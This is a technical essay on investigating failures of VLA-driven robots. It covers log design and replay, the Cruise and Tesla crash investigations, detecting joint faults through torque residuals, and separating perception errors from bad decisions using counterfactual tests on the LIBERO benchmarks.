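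A record of human input can show what caused a failure without any analysis of the software. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If a robot's log leaves out the remote operator's joystick input, investigators may spend weeks searching the neural network for the cause of a movement the operator made.

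### How much storage this takes

Take a robot with four cameras. Suppose the model receives each image at 224 × 224 pixels with three bytes per pixel and computes a new chunk twice a second. The images then take

4 × 224 × 224 × 3 × 2 ≈ 1.2 million bytes per second,

or 4.3 gigabytes (GB) an hour without compression. Suppose also that a chunk holds 50 commands of 18 numbers each, at four bytes per number. The starting noise has the same size as the chunk. For 18 joints, the log keeps the commanded position, the measured position and the motor current 50 times a second. Ordinary compressed video from all four cameras, at 4 megabits per second each, covers what happened between the moments when the model received an image.

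| Data | GB per hour |
|---|---|
| Exact model images | 4.34 |
| Action chunks | 0.03 |
| Starting noise | 0.03 |
| Joint data | 0.04 |
| Compressed video | 7.20 |
| **Total** | **11.6** |

An eight-hour day produces 93 GB of data, so a one-terabyte drive can hold almost eleven such days before it starts to overwrite the oldest data. The noise and the chunks together make up about half a percent of the total, so saving space is a poor reason to leave them out. The images take up the most space, and in a home they also raise privacy concerns. Winfield, Booth and colleagues note this conflict between transparency and privacy in a toy robot with cameras for eyes.

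Activations take far more space to store. For a network with 18 layers that represents its input as 800 tokens, with 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, one run produces 59 million bytes of activations. At two runs a second, that is 425 GB an hour, more than thirty times the total for everything in the table. It makes more sense to keep the inputs and recompute the activations when somebody needs them.

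### Replaying the model

To replay a moment of a failed run, an investigator loads the logged model version, gives it the logged images, instruction, joint positions and noise, and compares the new action chunk with the logged one. The new chunk serves as a prediction to check the log against, which a VLA otherwise doesn't provide. If the logged chunk closed the gripper 3 cm short of the bowl and the replayed chunk does too, the network computes that movement from those inputs. If the replayed chunk reaches the bowl, something on the robot differed from the record, such as an outdated set of weights or a damaged image. The comparison shows whether the robot ran the model that its owner thinks it ran, but not what a correct command would have been.

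The investigator can also keep the inputs the same and draw new noise. If 97 of 100 draws produce a chunk that reaches the bowl, the robot had an unlucky draw, and a developer might deal with that by having the model generate several chunks and choose among them. If only 3 draws do, the problem is in the inputs or the weights, and generating more chunks would hardly help.

Even with the right noise, the two chunks may not match exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software library and how many requests a server is handling at the time. The differences are usually tiny,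 but in a model that outputs tokens, a rounding error can change which token is selected when two have almost the same score. In OpenVLA, this would typically shift a movement token to a neighbouring bin, a change of 1/256 of the range. In π0.5's subtask text, it could turn "plate" into "bowl". An investigator can estimate how much rounding matters by repeating the replay on several machines and comparing the chunks.

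Timing errors in the log also make the replay inaccurate. If the clock for the images runs 40 milliseconds behind the clock for the joints and the arm moves at half a metre per second, the replay pairs each image with a hand position that is 2 cm off. For this reason, the draft recorder stores both the robot's own time and the recorder's time.

When an investigator corrects an input and replays the model on logged data, the result is reliable for only one chunk at a time. Suppose the correction makes the first chunk aim 3 cm further. The next logged image still shows the hand where the failed run took it, so from then on the model receives images that don't reflect its new command. Whether the corrected chunk would have led to a successful grasp depends on friction, how the bowl tips and every chunk that follows, so answering that takes a simulator or the robot itself. Some counterfactuals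 are easier to answer. Whether a car could have stopped in time depends mostly on speed, distance and brakes, and engineers calculated this after a crash in San Francisco.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out to protect business information.

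The car was not driven by a VLA. Its software had separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and collision detection, although some of them used machine learning. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines scattered through the two reports. The main events, in seconds before and after the car hit the pedestrian, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
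| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian now fit a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her while the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
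| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The event lasted 9.6 seconds from the moment she landed in the lane. A recorder that stored one image every 10 seconds could have missed it.

Exponent could explain the second movement step by step. Just before the impact, the car's lidars (laser distance sensors) detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software's estimate of her position was wrong. The collision detector relied on that estimate and classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a manoeuvre to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and drove on.

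The records also showed that the car did not drive on because of a classification error. The software had repeatedly lost track of the object in front of it being a pedestrian, but after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so the label did not affect its response. Exponent could establish this because engineers had written the rule down.

Exponent calls the car's misclassification of the collision the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. But it also says that correcting either one would probably have kept the car where it was, so we can infer little from the ranking about which mattered more. Exponent did identify a fault that Cruise could repair. According to a record from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 over the car's behaviour after a collision. The recall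 names the collision detection subsystem.

Exponent said it could not assign a single root cause to the incident as a whole. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", cases where every part works as built but the design is inadequate for the situation. The same difficulty arises when a VLA reaches for the wrong spot even though every multiplication is correct.

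The reports do not settle whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented it, but the car issued the command about half a second later than that. Yet Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, which happened more than two seconds before that deadline. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the redactions make it harder. Koopman relies on the braking calculation and argues that the car had time to stop. Exponent emphasises that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well, which is a different standard.

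The published analysis shows what the car's software predicted at each moment, but it doesn't explain what in the model's training or internal computation led to those predictions. While the pedestrian crossed its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the software failed to anticipate that she might come back into the lane, which Exponent lists as a contributing factor.

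If a VLA had been driving, investigators could have reconstructed much less of the chain. The log would still contain the images, the wheel speeds and the command to move off at 1.83 seconds, and investigators could replay the model to confirm that it produced this command. But the estimate of the pedestrian's position, the collision type and the check against the map would not exist as separate numbers unless the designers had added them. Exponent's explanation of the second movement relies entirely on such numbers. An arm that closes its gripper on a person's hand would present the same problem, though this is an inference from cars, since neither this case nor the Tesla cases involved a robot arm or a humanoid.

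### When the data exist but people don't have them

The car recorded the crash well, but the right people did not immediately know what had happened. At 12:53 a.m. on the night of the crash, Cruise posted a press release that mentioned neither the second movement nor the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the people who drafted it did not yet know about either. Cruise began copying the car's data at 1:30 a.m. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was available at 2:14, but Cruise's system notified employees only at 6:28, after it had processed everything else. By then a company engineer had worked out from other data that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

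Later that day Cruise briefed regulators, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) afterwards accused it of leaving out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, with internet problems in three meetings, but had failed to mention the dragging. Forensic reviewers could not conclusively determine which video the DMV was shown, and investigators could not tell from the incident database who had opened particular photos of the scene. Although the car's movements were recorded to a hundredth of a second, investigators had to piece together the company's handling of the evidence from messages and memories. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report covers Cruise's internal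 discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disagreed about whether crucial data existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend.

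Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" with video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said in the lawsuit that the data could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly to examine a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes, he found key data that the system had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tesla said that it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data were there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

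The recovered data showed that Tesla had received the snapshot, but they can't show whether Tesla hid it or lost track of it, because an upload record doesn't reveal intent. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued before the trial that data and video showed Autopilot detecting the Tahoe and then failing to warn the driver. Tesla denied nearly all of the lawsuit's allegations. If the lawyers were right, perception worked and the fault came later, but that would not explain why Autopilot gave no warning.

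In August 2025 the jury held Tesla partly responsible for the crash. The company's share was $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, 2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defective design: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed, and its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate. Neither theory required the jury to know what happened inside the software during the last seconds before the crash.

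A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

The owner of a robot that runs on a supplier's cloud model could end up in the plaintiffs' position. The supplier's servers receive the images and compute the action chunks, and the supplier may be a defendant after an accident. Keeping a second copy of the log on the robot would avoid much of the dispute, provided the copy stops overwriting itself after a collision or an emergency stop and the owner can read it without the supplier's help. For the robot in the storage estimate, the log of the last ten minutes before an accident would take up about 2 GB.

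## Can a hardware fault be told from a bad command?

The arm is the easiest part of a VLA-driven robot to check after a failure. The log contains the command, sensors measure how the joints responded, and a physics model predicts how healthy joints would have responded. An investigator can compute the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted responses, without knowing anything about the network. Establishing that a hardware fault caused the failure is harder, and a policy that adapts to a worn joint can mask the wear.

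### Twenty millimetres commanded, twelve realised

Suppose the VLA commands the hand to move 20 mm toward the black bowl just before the gripper closes, and the joint sensors show a movement of 12 mm, with measurement noise of 1 mm. If healthy arms followed their commands exactly, the residual would be 12 − 20 = −8 mm, or eight times the noise.

But healthy arms miss their commands too. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between commanded and executed motion as a share of the command's size. The gap was 32.9% on a new arm and 35.0% on an arm of the same model after a year of use. In simulation, where they measured the gap differently, it was 23.4% on an undisturbed arm and between 38.7% and 56.3% with simulated wear, heat or a heavy load. The prediction should therefore be how far the same arm moves when healthy. If it covers 16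 mm of a 20 mm command when healthy but covered only 12 mm this time, the residual is 12 − 16 = −4 mm. That is still four times the noise, and averaging over four similar movements would halve the noise.

Whether the weak arm explains the missed bowl depends on where the bowl was. Suppose the grasp works if the hand ends up within 10 mm of the right spot:

| Distance to the right spot | Miss with the weak arm | Miss with a healthy arm |
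|---|---|---|
| 18 mm | 6 mm (grasp works) | 2 mm (grasp works) |
| 24 mm | 12 mm (grasp fails) | 8 mm (grasp works) |
| 50 mm | 38 mm (grasp fails) | 34 mm (grasp fails) |

The residual is −4 mm in all three cases, but the fault caused the failure only when the right spot was 24 mm away. When it was 50 mm away, the command was so far off that even a perfect arm would have missed.

### Measuring torque instead of position

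A fault sometimes barely shows in the arm's position, because the low-level controller pushes harder when a joint lags, so a weakened motor may still reach its target. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) points out that feedback generally reduces a fault's effect, which makes the fault harder to detect. De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, show an experiment in which a motor loses 10% of its power with no visible sign in the joint positions or the commanded torques. A momentum-based residual does detect the loss, after some filtering.

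The momentum of the arm is p = M(q)q̇, where q̇ stands for the joint speeds and M(q) for the arm's inertia in its current posture. It changes according to

ṗ = τ − τ_f − α

Here τ is the commanded torque, τ_f is the part of it that goes missing because of a fault, and α collects gravity, friction and the effects of the arm's own motion, all of which come from a model. For an arm that starts at rest, the residual is

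r = K(∫(τ − α − r) dt − p)

Differentiating this and substituting the first equation gives ṙ = K(τ_f − r), so r moves toward the missing torque with a delay of about 1/K, or 0.02 seconds when K = 50 per second. If a motor receives a command for 10 newton metres (Nm) and delivers 7, its residual settles at 3 Nm. As long as the model is accurate, each joint's residual responds only to a fault in that joint. The method doesn't depend on what produced the command, so it works as well under a VLA as under a conventional planner.

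### What looks like a weak motor

Anything else that changes the arm's momentum unexpectedly has the same effect on r. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, detect collisions by treating them as motor faults, and *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) uses a similar residual to detect contact on legged robots. A residual of 3 Nm could therefore come from a weak motor, a bowl in the way, or even a bad command. If the VLA sends the hand to a point 8 mm below the tabletop, the hand stops at the surface and the residual rises, even though the motors are working properly.

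The pattern across joints helps to tell a push from a weak motor. A weak motor affects one joint, while a push loads only the joints between the point of contact and the base, usually several at once. But a push on the first link also registers at the first joint alone. According to De Luca, an arm can separate only as many simultaneous faults as it has joints. Possible motor faults already reach that limit, so to include force-sensor faults engineers again have to assume that faults occur one at a time. Brambilla, Capisani and colleagues, in *Second Order Sliding Mode Observers for Fault Detection of Robot Manipulators*, likewise detect a single fault in either a motor or a sensor. Gaz, Cristofaro and De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of actuator faults and collisions*, did tell motor faults from collisions in simulations of a two-link arm. An arm that handles bowls all day touches things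 constantly, so a weak motor and a contact will often coincide.

Calibration errors can also look like a hardware fault. Many arms have no torque sensors, so software estimates torque by multiplying the motor current by a constant. If that constant is 10% too high, a healthy motor seems to have lost about 9% of its power. Changes in friction can also be mistaken for a fault, since friction varies with load, temperature and time. Haddadin and colleagues set the alarm threshold by recording the largest residual during motion without contact and adding a margin, but a threshold set on a cold arm may cause false alarms on a warm one. Sagar and Senanayake (2026) note in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* that most standard servo motors already report temperature, current and voltage. If the log includes these readings, an investigator can compare the failed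 run with a healthy one at the same temperature.

Position sensors can miss a real fault as well as indicate a false one. In the severe-wear setting of Lee and colleagues, the gears of the larger joints have about 0.75° of play in each direction, which shifts a hand 60 cm from such a joint by about 8 mm. A sensor on the motor's side of the gears records the full movement even though the hand didn't complete it, so the residual stays near zero. Finding the error takes an outside measurement, such as a camera image of the hand next to a marker on the table.

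### Joint faults in LIBERO

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested how much damage a known hardware fault does. They ran π0.5 on 40 LIBERO tasks, 50 times each, while they either locked one joint for the whole attempt or multiplied its friction by up to 300. The healthy simulated arm succeeded 96.6% of the time. Joint 0 is at the base and joint 6 is nearest the hand:

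| Faulty joint | Success when locked (%) | Success with 300 times the friction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| **Average** | **48.4** | **55.1** |

So a robot can have a serious fault that doesn't determine whether it completes the task. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which another VLA succeeded 97.5% of the time with one joint weakened, the same rate as with a healthy arm.

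The success rates also put a lower limit on the share of failures that the fault caused. With joint 5 locked, 13.1% of attempts failed, compared with 3.4% on the healthy arm. At least (13.1 − 3.4)/13.1, or 74%, of the failures with joint 5 locked would not have happened without the lock. With joint 2 locked, the figure is at least 95%. An investigator can't transfer these percentages to another robot. On a real arm of a different make, π0.5 failed every attempt at moving a bowl when the researchers locked joint 4 or 5, the two joints that did the least harm when locked in the simulation.

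Jo and colleagues use the friction results to argue that the robot sometimes fails even when the task is still possible. They reason that a stiff joint can still reach every position, yet success falls. I expect this argument holds for joint 1, where friction and locking give very different results. For joints 3 to 6 the results are almost the same, which may mean that the motors could hardly turn the stiff joints.

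They also locked a joint for part of an attempt, then released it and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy recovered, because the arm had drifted further from the situations in the demonstrations. By the end of such an attempt, every residual is near zero and the commands look wrong, even though the failure began with the locked joint.

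Knowing which joint was faulty did not help by itself. Jo and colleagues tested a geometric method that was given the identity of the locked joint and recalculated each step so that the other joints would bring the hand as close as possible to the VLA's target. Average success was 46.8% with this correction and 48.6% without it. They attribute this to small errors that remained at each step and to the arm moving into postures that were unfamiliar to the policy.

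### Inferring the fault from the arm's responses

Jo and colleagues' own method, J-PARC, leaves the VLA unchanged and adds two small networks. The first is trained to recognise from the last six steps of joint movement whether a joint is faulty and which one. The second uses the first network's output to adjust where the VLA sends the hand. The researchers trained it on pairs of runs from the same starting position, one healthy and one with a locked joint. The training target was no correction while the hand stayed within 2 cm of the healthy path, and a correction back toward the path once it moved farther away.

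J-PARC raised average success with a locked joint from 48.4% to 55.2%. It also raised success at the highest friction level from 55.1% to 59.2%, although its training included only locked joints. In a plot of the first network's output, runs with the same faulty joint cluster together, so the arm's movements carry information about where the fault is. An investigator would also need to know how often the network picks the wrong joint.

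*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani et al., 2026) describes a system that works without fault labels. It uses the last 16 steps of commands and responses to estimate how much of a commanded motion each joint still carries out, and combines this estimate with the geometry of how each joint moves the hand. All seven joints share one encoder, so when the system learns a pattern from one stalled joint, it can recognise that pattern in another. A second network then adds a small correction to the VLA's command.

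On 28 LIBERO tasks with joint 2 locked, CAPABLE raised success from 24.8% to 59.3%, although that joint had never failed in training. A network of the same size that treated the arm as a whole reached 41.9%. CAPABLE did slightly worse than that network when the motor had lost only part of its power (62.3% against 64.1%), which is closer to ordinary wear than a complete lock, and clearly worse when the joint's range was restricted (48.2% against 54.7%). A simpler geometric method, which shifts motion toward the joints that respond, raised success with joint 2 locked to 32.9% but lowered success on the healthy arm from 91.4% to 81.6%.

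These results make it harder to assign blame. In at least a third of the attempts with joint 2 locked, the same fault led to failure with the original policy and to success with CAPABLE. Similarly, a healthy arm would have grasped the bowl 24 mm away, but so would the weak arm if the VLA had commanded 30 mm, since it would have moved 18 mm. The joint caused the failure, and a more adaptable policy would have prevented it. The residual can establish the joint's role, but not whether the developer should have provided such a policy.

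### When compensation hides the fault

The arm in the example moves 60% of the commanded distance, so a policy has to command about 33 mm to move the hand 20 mm. If the policy learns to do this, the robot picks up the bowl and its success rate gives no reason to inspect the joint. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining on every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine when the right response may be to repair it.

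Lee and colleagues built a system that compares commands with executed movements while the robot works, and trains a small addition to the action expert to compensate for the difference. This raised π0.5's average success rate from 43% to 76% on the new arm and from 43% to 74% on the year-old one. Since the new arm gained about as much as the old one, the system was probably correcting ordinary inaccuracy more than wear.

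The model's weights change during operation, so an investigator needs the weights from the moment of a failure to replay it. A repair can also cause a failure. If a mechanic replaces the worn joint and the policy still commands 33 mm, the hand may overshoot the bowl. The log would then show a healthy arm and a bad command, and the investigator would need the maintenance record to find out why the command was bad.

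Comparing the command with the movement still reveals a hardware fault when the policy compensates for it, because a command of 33 mm produces a movement of only 20 mm. But some systems correct the command after it leaves the policy. The one that Sagar and Senanayake propose adjusts it according to the motors' temperature, current and voltage. If the VLA commands 20 mm, the correction raises this to 33 mm and the hand moves 20 mm, the VLA's command matches the movement and shows no fault, so the log has to include both commands.

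A policy can also make a fault harder to detect by relying less on the weak joint. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a policy that shifts effort from degraded joints to the others. A motor that has lost half its power produces a residual of half the commanded torque, so the residual is small when the policy commands little torque from that motor.

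It is unclear how quickly wear becomes a problem in practice. Sagar and Senanayake report that the developers of OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, blamed wear in a few joints for a sharp drop in success within weeks. By contrast, *AutoEval* (2025) found similar results after more than two months of continued use, with OpenVLA succeeding in 40, 46 and 1 of 50 attempts on three tests, compared with 39, 48 and 4 earlier. The paper partly credits software that limits the force on the joints.

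An owner could check for hidden wear by having the robot repeat a fixed motion at regular intervals, with the policy and all corrections switched off. Comparing the joints' responses with a recording from when the robot was new would show the wear even if the robot still picked up every bowl.

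## Can a perception fault be told from a bad decision?

Suppose the joint data show that the arm moved as commanded, but the gripper still closed 3 cm short of the bowl. The fault then lies between the camera and the command. A VLA doesn't output a bowl position there for an investigator to check. It turns image patches and the words of the instruction into tokens and passes them all through the same layers.

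Labels based on what the robot did can't make up for the missing position. In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort failures by the first error from which the robot did not recover, and put perception and reasoning in one group. They also use finer labels to try to separate the two. When a VLA called G0.5 had to press a button that matched a light, they attributed 90 of its 190 failures to misreading the light and 88 to not updating its response after the light changed. But a robot that keeps pressing the old button may have missed the change, or detected it and not acted on it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark provides only limited causal attribution.

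Asking the model what it sees doesn't reliably distinguish a perception fault from a bad decision. *VLAN* (2026) checks both whether navigation models name an obstacle correctly and whether the route they predict works. Llama 3.2 11B Vision named the wrong obstacle in about four fifths of its successful routes, so its answers didn't reliably show what the routes depended on. When a model names the obstacle correctly but predicts a bad route, the fault may still be in perception, because the model may have misjudged where the obstacle was.

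It is easier to test whether the robot would have succeeded if the image or the instruction had been different and everything else the same. If the grasp would have succeeded with a clean lens, the owner knows what to fix, whichever layers of the network the dirt affected.

### How much depends on the image

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time in the LIBERO tasks and measured how often VLAs still succeeded. OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 1.1% when the viewpoint changed. The table gives success rates in percent for some of their models and disturbances. Unlike OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera:

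| Model | Undisturbed | Viewpoint | Starting posture | Lighting | Background | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

Some of these changes moved the camera to twice its usual distance, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. OpenVLA failed 98.9% of the time with the new viewpoint and 23.5% without it. By the same calculation as for the locked joints, at least (98.9 − 23.5)/98.9, or 76%, of the failures would not have happened with the camera in its usual place, while the others might have happened anyway.

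The wrist camera probably helped so much because only the camera overlooking the table was moved. When the overview image was replaced with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, but success fell to almost zero when both images were black.

Newer models cope better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds in 85.7% of all LIBERO-Plus tests. Training can also make a model much less sensitive to camera position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that success with shifted cameras rose from 16.8% to 87.2% after training on the same moments rendered from several viewpoints. An investigator who finds a camera knocked out of place therefore needs figures for the exact model on the robot, although even those figures are averages over many runs.

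### Estimating what one change would have done

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, try to make this estimate for a particular image. Let c be the set of disturbances in the image, such as fog and blur, and r(c) the probability that the robot fails in this scene with this instruction. The benefit of removing disturbance k is

Δ_k = r(c) − r(c without k)

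If the risk is 0.7 with fog and blur and 0.2 with blur alone, removing the fog is worth 0.5.

Measuring Δ_k directly requires running the robot many times from the same starting state, with and without the fog. Sobolewski and colleagues instead train a separate model to estimate it from one image and the instruction. A ready-made encoder turns both into a list of numbers. From this list, one small network computes a representation of the scene, and another computes a representation of the disturbances, with four numbers for each known type. A third network predicts the risk of failure from the two representations. To estimate the benefit of removing fog, the model sets the four fog numbers to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and predicts the risk again.

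This works only if zero stands for "no fog" and the scene representation doesn't contain information about the fog. The training therefore pushes each block toward zero when its disturbance is absent and removes information about disturbances from the scene representation. It also compares the average predicted risk across groups of images. After the fog block is set to zero, images with fog and blur should have the same average as images with blur alone. The separation is incomplete, since a simple classifier could still partly recover from the scene representation which disturbances were present.

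The researchers ran 2,500 LIBERO attempts with each of two VLAs, using six types of disturbance alone and in 17 combinations. They then compared the estimates with differences in the measured failure rates. With combined disturbances, the average errors were:

| Method | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scene and disturbance representations | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| One model without this separation | 0.265 | 0.169 |
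| General vision-language models | 0.237 to 0.308 | 0.252 to 0.310 |

An error of 0.101 means the estimate was off by about ten percentage points. The general models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The stronger ones detected the disturbances with more than 90% accuracy, so noticing fog is evidently much easier than telling whether it affects a particular policy. However, the comparison favours the trained model, which learned from about 1,500 attempts by the same policy, while the general models saw one success and one failure per disturbance, plus an undisturbed pair. The general models also gave responsibility scores from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled and treated as differences in risk.

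The main weakness for explaining a single failure is that the "correct" values are averages over ten tasks and many starting positions. A model with a low error gets the average effect of fog right, but it could still be wrong about fog in one particular scene. The model's estimate for fog did vary with the fog's density, which is some evidence that it goes beyond averages.

The method also covers only types of disturbance labelled in the training data. The test on a real arm consisted of 150 attempts at one task, 25 per condition. The method's estimates were close to the measured effects (0.96 estimated and 0.96 measured for near-darkness, 0.03 and 0.04 for an extra object), but with 25 attempts per condition, a difference of 0.04 is a single failure.

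Undisturbed attempts are even harder to assess. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the predicted risk scored 0.510 at separating failures from successes using the first image of undisturbed OpenVLA attempts, and only 0.723 using the last. When the robot fails despite a clean image, the method provides very little information, and a bad decision is a more likely explanation in those cases. A small Δ for every known disturbance doesn't establish a bad decision either, because the cause may be a disturbance that isn't on the list.

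### When either disturbance is enough

Suppose that fog and blur affect a robot's chance of failure like this:

| Disturbances in the image | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Fog only | 0.85 |
| Blur only | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The image in the failed run had both fog and blur. Removing both lowers the risk of failure from 0.90 to 0.10, but removing only one lowers it to just 0.85, because either is enough to make failure likely. The failure therefore can't be attributed to fog or blur alone, and an investigator who removed them only one at a time might wrongly conclude that the image hardly mattered.

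The gain from each repair also depends on the order. Removing either the fog or the blur first gains 0.05, and removing the other then gains 0.75. The Shapley value averages each disturbance's gain over the two orders, which assigns 0.40 to each. These shares add up to the full 0.80, but the even split is a convention, and an owner who removed just the fog would still gain only 0.05.

Sobolewski and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenVLA with bad lighting and a shifted viewpoint. Their model estimated a gain of 0.04 from correcting the lighting, 0.19 from correcting the viewpoint and 0.86 from correcting both, close to the measured 0.85. For π0.5, which is mainly sensitive to blur, the separate gains were mostly additive.

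Conversely, a robot may cope with fog or blur alone and fail only when both are present. Removing either one would then prevent the failure, so the gains from removing each separately add up to more than the gain from removing both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT and found that they did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. An investigator therefore has to test combinations as well as single disturbances. Six types of disturbance give 64 combinations, counting the undisturbed image, and Sobolewski and colleagues ran 24 of them.

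### Misread instructions

The instruction is easier to change than the scene. In a replay, an investigator can replace "bowl" with "plate" and see whether the action chunk changes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested this kind of change on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They measured how much the altered text affected the predicted movement through each layer of the action expert.

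Reversing directions or leaving out the instruction had strong effects. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as much as using a synonym. A robot asked for a bowl that isn't there might therefore start moving much as it would if the instruction had named something on the table.

A word's strong effect on the movement does not show that the model understood it. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they can show that "left" influences the movement but not that it sends the arm left. Their results for individual layers of π0.5 are also uncertain because they relied mostly on a fast approximation. Its results correlated with the exact method's at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5.

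In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on a real arm with three identical cups, using 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others. When they asked for the left or right cup, the gripper touched the correct one in only 20% and 30% of attempts, respectively.

In simulation, π0.5 completed 51.7% of the LIBERO tasks with no instruction, because the scene alone often indicates the task. When Fang and colleagues asked for a new task in a familiar scene, it did the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the old one in 60.9%. *LangGap* (2026) reports that π0.5 failed all 260 attempts in which the instruction named a new place to put the object.

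Changing the image can prevent many of these apparent failures to follow language. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene in one set of tasks, π0.5's success rate on the same new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The counterfactual test therefore suggests that both the image and the instruction contribute to the failures, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

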